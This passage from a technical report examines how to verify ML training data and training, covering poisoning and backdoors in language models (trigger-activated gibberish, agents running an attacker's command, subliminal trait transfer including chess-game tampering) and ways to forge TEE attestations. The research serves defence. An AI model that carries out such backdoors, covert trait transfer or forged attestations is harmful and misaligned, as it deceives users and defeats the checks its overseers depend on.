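| Someone has inspected the content and labels | Relabelling and filtering | Faults that inspectors miss or can't recognise |
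| The data represents the conditions of use | Coverage requirements | Conditions that nobody listed |

### Unaltered files and recorded origins

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. If the builders of the sign reader publish the hash of their 19,829 photographs, anyone with a copy can recompute it, and changing a single pixel will give a different number. A digital signature on the hash shows who published it.

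*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system that does this for datasets, software and finished models. Each item gets a manifest, a signed file containing its hashes and links to the items used to make it. A user can follow these links from a model back to its original data.

Stokes and colleagues observe that public datasets rarely come with more than an MD5 hash on a website, and attackers can produce two files with the same MD5 hash. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy some of these addresses and change what later users download. Records of origin are also patchy. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that popular hosting sites omitted the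 licence for more than 70% of them and had error rates above 50%.

A manifest reveals changes made after someone signed the files, so even a perfect one would not prevent poisoning in general, despite the title of the paper by Stokes and colleagues. If an attacker adds mislabelled photographs of stop signs before the builders compute the hash, the poisoned set will pass every later check. The system also assumes that the computers, databases and certificate authorities behind it are secure. A manifest doesn't show the order in which the builders trained on the photographs, or prove that they trained on them at all, which the next section discusses.

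### Wrong labels

Genuine files often contain mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined the test sets of 10 popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people checked them, giving an estimated average error rate of at least 3.3%. Correcting or removing these labels did not change how the benchmarks ranked models.

That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but assurance depends on the error rate itself. Suppose the sign reader disagrees with 2% of its test labels, and 3.3% of those labels are wrong. Its real error rate could then be anywhere from 1.3% to 5.3%. The worst case is that the sign reader repeats every labelling mistake, which is quite possible if the same people labelled the training pictures. The held-out bound from the section on proofs assumes the labels are correct, and its margin for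 10,000 pictures was only 1.5 percentage points. Relabelling the test set would then probably be a better use of money than enlarging it.

### What a random inspection finds

Deliberate faults are harder to find because there may be very few of them. Suppose 250 bad documents are hidden among 10 million, and inspectors read 10,000 documents chosen at random. Each bad document has a 99.9% chance of going unread, so the chance that the inspectors miss all 250 is about 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one, they would need to read about 119,000 documents.

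Finding one bad document doesn't remove the others. If 100 were too few to do harm, the inspectors would still have to find 150 of the 250, which would mean reading about 6 million documents at random. All of this assumes that they can recognise a bad document.

Automatic filters can examine every document, but most are designed to detect low quality rather than malice. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting text in the public comment sections of websites. They estimated that 3.4% of crawled pages have such comments, that 71.9% of planted comments survive conversion to plain text, and that 5.5% of those pages pass the filters of a modern data pipeline. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could reach the training data through 0.13% of crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067%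 of the documents in the dataset they studied. The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones, since only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed. Planted advertisements, however, did not reach the training text.

### Pictures of the right roads

A dataset of road signs can be authentic and correctly labelled but contain no pictures of snowy signs. A coverage requirement lists the conditions that the data must include and the minimum number of examples of each. For the sign reader, the builders might want 95% confidence that the true error on snowy signs is at most 2 percentage points above the measured error. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes ln(20)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 snowy test pictures.

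Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, dusk and glare, have 1,024 combinations, and testing them all to the same standard would take 3.8 million pictures. The builders therefore have to use their knowledge of roads to choose which combinations matter.

They will also miss some conditions. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommends working out in advance what would happen if an attack, unfamiliar inputs or drifting data made a model's error rate jump. Builders also need a way to notice the jump, and the guidance points out that they can't rely on the model for this.

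### 250 documents

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the percentage of training data an attacker poisons hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. Researchers used to express the amount of bad data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training set. This made large models look safe, because a fixed percentage of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant.

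Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained half the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and the other half, all from the two smallest sizes, on about 10 or 40. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest model's training data contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce normal text until the trigger phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish.

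They measured success by how much perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose after the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. For the largest model, the 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

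The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor.

One plausible explanation is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. However, continued training on clean text did slowly weaken the backdoor in a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

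Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

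Model size appears to affect susceptibility to poisoning, even if the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, reports that larger language models are more susceptible than smaller ones and learn harmful behaviour from very little malicious data. Souly and colleagues cite the same conclusion from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), which tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

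Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion weights misclassify more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that in another experiment from that study, the largest model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

Larger models can be more susceptible to poisoning even if the number of documents needed to poison them stays constant. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean text along with model size. The same 250 documents poisoned the smallest model at 0.0035% of its training text and the largest at 0.00016%, a share about 22 times smaller. If model size made no difference, the extra clean text should have made none either. That is possible, but if clean text dilutes poison at all, the larger models' greater susceptibility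 probably offset the dilution.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether poisoning survives later training, and they appear to disagree about whether it survives better in larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. When a request contained the trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, the agents ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts respectively. Graf and colleagues instead planted a preference for one company over another, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

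The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes how a model behaves in situations absent from the fine-tuning data, but it can easily shift a general preference. If this explanation is right, larger models are better both at remembering rare rules and at learning from new training, and the attack determines which ability matters. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the models in both studies were tiny by 2026 standards.

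The number 250 shouldn't be taken as a universal threshold either. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger and cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The effect was far weaker than in the gibberish experiment, despite ten times as many poisoned documents. A 1.4% rate is still worrying for an agent that handles many requests.

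### Why good test scores are weak evidence

The poisoned agents did well on ordinary tests. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. They never ran the attacker's command on the standard test prompts.

Mathematically, small amounts of poison should have little effect on clean performance. If a share ε of the data is bad, then under smoothness conditions the best weights move by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it only in proportion to ε². Poisoning 0.1% of the data would therefore raise the clean loss by about a millionth of some constant.

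Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a version of this square law but show that real language models don't follow it. In their experiments, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, though they used random corruption and larger poisoned shares than most backdoor studies. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible, because training that ignores extreme examples to limit the poison also loses useful information. The square law is therefore at best a rough guide, and whether or not it holds, an average over clean inputs is the wrong test for a fault that needs a trigger.

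### Outvoting the poison

Some defences come with a proof. The best known is by Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples into k separate parts, using a rule that looks only at the example itself.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

An extra photograph goes into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose the builders of the sign reader train 100 models, and 70 classify a certain picture as "stop" while 20 classify it as "80". Each bad photograph can move at most one vote from "stop" to "80", which reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 bad photographs the lead is still at least 2, so the answer can't have changed. In general, the certified number is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing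 photograph counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same picture is safe against 12 alterations.

The builders can use this guarantee without a clean dataset. The theorem covers any two datasets that differ by no more than the certified number of examples, so if 24 of the photographs they already have are bad, the answer is the same as it would have been without them. The proof does require each model to depend only on the examples in its part, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed before training, which also makes the order in which the data arrives irrelevant.

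The number of changes a certificate covers can be quite small. For photographs of 43 types of German road sign, with around 1,000 of each type, at least half of the test pictures were certified against 20 insertions or removals, about 0.05% of the training set. The number was nine for CIFAR-10 and over 500 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. If attackers can change only labels, every model can learn from all the unlabelled pictures, and the figure for road signs rises to 176.

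Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of it. With 100 parts, each of the sign reader's models would train on about 198 photographs, or 20 per sign type. Levine and Feizi's label-flipping defence for MNIST kept accuracy above 93%, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 99%. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) likewise found that more parts meant lower accuracy but fewer of the errors the attacker wanted. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80%, and these targeted errors stayed below 1% until more than 15% of the data was bad. When 40% of the data was bad, they reached 28%. These figures are measurements rather than guarantees, since 15 votes can certify a prediction against at most seven changes to the data.

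Such a certificate looks impractical for language models. Certifying against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in Souly's experiment among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, compared with the original's 13 billion.

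The basic proof assumes that one bad example always flips a model's vote, which is very pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many changed labels it takes to flip each model's vote. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 10 parts and using this information tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, for the median picture, than 1,000 parts without it. However, the exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks, and the available methods for ordinary networks give looser results.

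Partition voting may leave little room for a fundamentally better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn as much as possible from limited data. A constant factor can still matter a lot in practice, as the improvement from Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggests.

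Partition voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, wouldn't fool a cleanly trained system by itself. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes this assumption because the vote gives the answer that clean training would have given for the same stickered sign. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this limitation by certifying robustness to changes in the training data and the input together. Its methods include adding noise during training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model.

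### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that looks unrelated to them. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the same one. This result challenges the usual assumption in dataset inspection that bad examples contain something bad.

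An instruction to love owls slightly changes a model's internal activity, and therefore which numbers it tends to write. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers by making a similar internal change, which also gives it the love of owls. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency. In small models from the Pythia family, 40–92% of the effect remained, compared with 5–36% in another family. So the data contains information about the trait in a form that no human reader would notice.

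Subliminal learning depends strongly on how the student model is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student of a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standard opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when they removed that instruction. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

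Tang and colleagues partly contradict this. They found transfer in a small model even when they trained all of its weights, and much weaker transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the preference more strongly than every comparison model, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

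*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that many of these experiments can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. But more serious traits than a fondness for owls can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Teacher and student shared a base model in these experiments, and some of the results depended on giving the student the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the text.

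*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most troubling result for dataset verification. Teacher models were instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary questions concisely, and filters removed every recognisable reference to the target. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the filtered answers. None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped the attack, including a filter given exact details of how it worked and a model that paraphrased every answer. Some of the signal was probably in the style. One answer that the informed filter caught began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and another listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party.

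This attack needs far more bad data than the gibberish backdoor. In the main experiments, every answer in the dataset came from the biased teacher, and when the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage of biased answers rather than their number. That fits the earlier suggestion about triggers, since clean answers to ordinary questions do counteract a general preference. Recording where the data came from could therefore be more useful here than inspecting it. Builders who know that one model wrote 40% of their data can test that model or leave its answers out, even if every answer looks harmless. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with audits of the trained model. The audits caught some of their attacks but did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

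## Attestation and proofs of training: what trusted hardware guarantees

The records in the previous section can show which photographs the builders of the sign reader had, but not which ones they trained it on. The builders could publish the hash of a clean dataset and train on a different one. Trusted hardware could provide the missing evidence, because a suitable chip can sign a statement identifying the program it ran and the data it used.

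### How remote attestation works

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change every program's memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor blocks this access and encrypts the program's data before sending it to the memory chips. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. Nvidia offers a similar mode on some of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The industry calls this confidential computing.

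Suppose the builders train the sign reader in a TEE and a carmaker in another country wants to check this. Remote attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads it. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The program runs, and hands the chip a hash of its output.
3. The chip signs both hashes, along with the version of its own firmware, using a private key that outside software can't read.
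4. The carmaker checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The carmaker compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected.

If everything matches, the carmaker knows that a program with that hash produced that output on a genuine chip, provided that the isolation works and nobody has extracted the key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. The carmaker also can't tell from the measurement alone what the code does. Someone has to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash, which means relying on a compiler again.

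The carmaker may not know which machine is receiving its data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on connections that use attestation, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. It found that an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

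Relying on the certificate in step 4 also requires trusting the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the protocol stops a chip maker and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake TEE.

### Signed claims about a model

Companies often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's training data, training method and test results. Readers usually have to take the company's word for it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use attestation to make these claims checkable. Their system runs four programs in SGX:

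- The dataset program hashes the training data and signs a summary of its composition, such as the proportion of women or, for the sign reader, of snowy photographs.
- The training program trains the model and signs the hashes of the data, the architecture, the settings and the finished model together.
- The metric program measures accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set and signs the result with the hashes of the model and the test set.
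- The inference program signs the hashes of an input, the model and the model's answer.

The hashes link these claims. If a car reads a sign as "stop", an investigator could check that the answer came from a particular model, that this model was trained on a particular dataset, and that 5% of the dataset's photographs showed snow.

Attestation adds very little to training time. In experiments by Duddu and colleagues, the overhead was at most 0.32%. Their largest image network, with 14.7 million weights, took 644 minutes to train, and hashing and signing added 1.39 seconds. But the baseline was training that already ran in a TEE on an ordinary processor, so these figures exclude the TEE's own overhead. Training was also slow for a dataset of 11,852 small photographs, and the team had not yet tried GPUs.

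Each attestation takes roughly 30 milliseconds. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to answer, so attesting every answer made it about 40 times slower. The inference program can instead create its own signing key, have the chip attest that key once, and then sign each answer itself. This cut the extra time for the smallest model to 0.88 milliseconds per answer.

Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct. For example, it can show that a model's builders used a privacy-preserving training algorithm, but not that they implemented it properly. An outside certifier has to judge whether the test set is good.

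The signed accuracy also doesn't show how many other models the builders tried on the same pictures before they published the best result, so the carmaker can't tell how large a margin the held-out bound needs.

Attestation helps prevent the undetectable backdoors that a supplier can plant by tampering with random numbers. If the attested program gets its random numbers from inside the TEE, the supplier can't choose them. The supplier could still discard runs it doesn't like, but would have to train about a million models to get a result that occurs once in a million runs.

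### Proof-of-learning and data forging

A customer who doesn't trust the trainer's chips can check the training itself. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batches used in each interval. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training steps and checks that the resulting weights are nearly the same as the saved ones.

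The main difficulty is that even an honest trainer's results won't exactly match the verifier's, because GPUs add numbers in different orders and therefore round them differently. The verifier has to allow a small error, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide a false history within it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers in which researchers faked such histories.

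In data forging, the owner of a model replaces a batch in the saved training history with different examples that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The owner can then deny having trained on someone's private photograph, or claim to have made the model forget it.

A tiny model shows why forging a training batch can work. Suppose the model has one weight, w = 0.1, its score for an input x is wx, and the target is 1. With squared error, the gradient is 2(wx − 1)x, which is −4.8 for both x = 4 and x = 6. Training on either input changes the weight by the same amount, so no one can tell from the weight which one the trainer used. But a forged batch for a model with a million weights has to match a million gradient values at once.

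Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how close the errors from known forging attacks come to honest rounding errors. They first measured the honest errors as the distance between the original and recomputed weights. Repeating a training step on the same GPU usually gave an error of about 10⁻⁸, and using a different GPU never gave more than about 10⁻⁶. They then forged batches for two small image classifiers. Replacing every example in a batch gave an error between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, which any verifier would notice.

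The forgeries came within rounding error only for a network that classifies handwritten digits, late in its training, when one example in a batch of 1,000 was replaced, and even then not reliably. The owner would also have to forge every earlier batch that contained the unwanted example, and those forgeries were easy to detect. No forgery came within rounding error for the larger network, which had 5.75 million weights.

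This is good evidence against the existing attacks, which search the dataset for similar examples. Suliman and colleagues also considered attackers who construct new examples. For fully connected networks, finding a batch with exactly the same gradient means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But a solution must consist of valid pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ordinary labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible, but nobody has proved this.

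Verifiers also have to choose the permitted error carefully. If they measure an error of 10⁻⁸ on their own GPU and use that as the limit, they may reject an honest trainer who used a different one, but a higher limit makes forgery easier.

### Re-running the training exactly

Srivastava and colleagues make different GPUs produce identical weights, so no margin of error is needed. The trainer does each calculation with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after every layer. This rounding discards the digits where most of the differences between GPUs occur.

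Some results fall almost halfway between two permitted values. If we round to whole numbers, one GPU might compute 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another computes 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in these borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

The two parties then each build a Merkle tree by hashing every saved copy of their weights, hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. If the final hashes match, the saved weights are identical. If they don't, the parties work down the tree to find the first saved copy that differs, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million copies. A judge only has to repeat the training between that copy and the previous one to see who is wrong.

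The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is a bigger problem than time, because the records for ResNet-50 took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes for the full run of roughly 78,000 steps. The auditor needed to correct only about 25 values per step, so nearly all of these records were unnecessary, but nobody yet knows how to predict which values will need correcting.

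The customer has to trust at least one auditor, and the trainer has to show that auditor the data and the weights. A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding directions to favour one model over another. With n borderline cases there are up to 2ⁿ possible models, but they all come from the agreed data and differ very little, so this probably isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor. (Backdoors that ordinary rounding on honest chips triggers are a different problem, which the next section discusses.)

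An exact re-run would also reproduce an undetectable backdoor if the trainer had hidden one in the random numbers. It would be safer if both parties used a standard random number generator with a starting value chosen by the customer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince anyone that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The trainer then expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if an equation is false, checking it at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error. With a degree of a million and 2²⁵⁵ possible points, the chance of missing the error is less than 1 in 2²³⁵. The verifier can therefore check a few random points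 instead of repeating the calculation.

Proving that training was done as claimed takes the trainer far more computation than training alone. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. With batches of 16, one pass through the sign reader's 19,829 photographs takes 1,240 steps, so proving that pass for a network of this size would take nearly 13 days.

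Fine-tuning is easier to prove if it trains only a small addition to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the addition. At 17 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, but checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

The newest system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is much faster because it proves the performance of a finished language model instead of proving its training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. For a passage of 512 tokens, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of separate timings for the parts of the calculation, on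 synthetic data, so a complete run might take longer.

This is a held-out test enforced by cryptography, because the commitment proves that the builders chose the model before they saw the test examples. That closes the gap in the signed accuracy claims above. However, 10,000 passages at 50 seconds each would take nearly six days, and the proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights. The proof also doesn't cover the training data. A model with a backdoor would pass as long as the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a general guarantee of safety or provenance.

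In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove how the largest models were trained. They object that existing proofs replace the GPU's arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, and so verify a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Under their proposal, the trainer would publish hashes of the data, architecture and starting weights before training, and hashes of intermediate results during training. An independent device would record the traffic between the machines. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the trainer would have to prove only those.

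They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. For zero-knowledge proofs, an earlier estimate of the overhead was about 500,000 times. But nobody has built the complete system, and they expect even a proof of concept to take about three years. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both increasingly important for frontier models.

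Random checks can also easily miss a few hundred bad steps among a million, just as random inspection of a dataset can miss bad examples.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested training (Duddu and colleagues) | 14.7 million weights | At most 0.32% more time than in a TEE without attestation | The chip, its maker and anyone with physical access |
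| Exact re-running (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, and an auditor repeats it | At least one auditor |
| Proof of each full training step (Kaizen) | 10 million | About 15 minutes per step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens | Cryptographic assumptions, and some other evidence about training |

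### Attacks on encrypted memory

Attestation is the only method in the table that adds almost no overhead to training, so it would be very useful if it were reliable. But since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown how to forge attestations with inexpensive equipment.

Several of these attacks exploit the fact that servers always encrypt identical data at the same memory address to the same encrypted text. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, call this a step back from the older version of SGX for personal computers. Intel made the change so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

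An attacker who can open the server can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. WireTap, published in 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used one to record encrypted traffic. The researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values with their contents, and Intel acknowledges that this could expose SGX attestation keys. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the setup costs about $1,000.

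Battering RAM, published around the same time, costs less than $50. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can copy encrypted data from one place to another. On Intel machines this gave the attackers access to the contents of protected memory. On AMD machines, according to The Hacker News (2025), it let them insert backdoors into virtual machines without raising suspicion.

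Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use, again for less than $1,000. Intel's signing software looks up table entries that depend on the secret key. Because identical entries look identical when encrypted, an observer can work out the key piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, then used it to sign attestations for programs that ran outside any TEE. They also ran AI workloads with no protection and passed Nvidia's attestation check using an attestation from a different computer.

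Anyone with such a key could sign every claim on a model card. For example, the builders could attest, without training anything, that they had trained the sign reader on 19,829 clean photographs and that it was 99.9% accurate.

An attacker can also obtain a false attestation without learning the signing key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 interposer that stops selected data from reaching the memory. The processor later reads the old data and can't detect that it is out of date, because it still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they used this to replace the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. The chip then signed the false measurement with its genuine key.

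### Which attacks the makers exclude

Chip makers do not promise to stop these attacks. In response to TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Arm took the same position on Battering RAM. Besides physical attacks, AMD's *TDXRay* also excludes from the threat model some known side channels, which leak information through a program's pattern of memory use. A software update can't fix the encryption. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), that would take a change to the encryption hardware inside the processor.

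*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model. On this view, the customer trusts the cloud company to guard its building but not to control the software on its machines. This is reasonable for someone renting a server from a large company with no interest in the result, because far more cloud staff presumably have access to the software than could open a server unnoticed.

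Ruling out physical attacks is much less reasonable for proofs of training, because an AI developer that trains a model in its own data centre has physical access to every chip and an obvious reason to exaggerate its results. The threat model therefore excludes the developer, whom the carmaker most needs to check. Chuang and colleagues make a similar complaint about blockchain systems, which use TEEs so that users don't have to trust the operator.

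*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the machine, such as a cloud company with no incentive to favour either side. This seems sensible, but the customer then has to know that the attestation came from the neutral party's building. The diversion attacks show that ordinary attestation doesn't establish this, so the host would have to provide separate evidence of location.

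Some attacks work even within the hardware makers' own threat models. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes an attack called Mior on AMD's SEV-SNP. While the machine starts up, the attacker redirects some of the security processor's writes from main memory to a graphics card. This leaves the table that protects the virtual machines' memory incomplete, but the startup checks still pass. The researchers could read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, and they made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one.

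Mior requires a suitable device and control of the server's software and firmware, but no interposer. AMD tells customers not to trust the server's firmware, so it treats Mior as a flaw to fix. AMD has listed one firmware update and planned another for December. The researchers had tested the attack on only one processor, and think that two older generations may also be vulnerable. Until the carmaker can confirm that an AMD server has the fixes, a valid attestation from that server is weaker evidence.

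### Flipped bits and hidden circuits

Even with genuine attestation, the weights can change after the chip has measured them. A Rowhammer attack, for example, reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated such an attack, GPUHammer, on an Nvidia GPU and showed that a single flipped bit could ruin an image classifier's accuracy.

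One bit can matter this much because of how computers store weights. A 16-bit number has five bits for its exponent, and flipping the highest of them turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. That one weight can then overwhelm all the others. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which repairs isolated flipped bits. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that a newer attack on workstation GPUs, GPUThor, casts doubt on this advice. (Chips also make such errors by accident, which a later section covers.)

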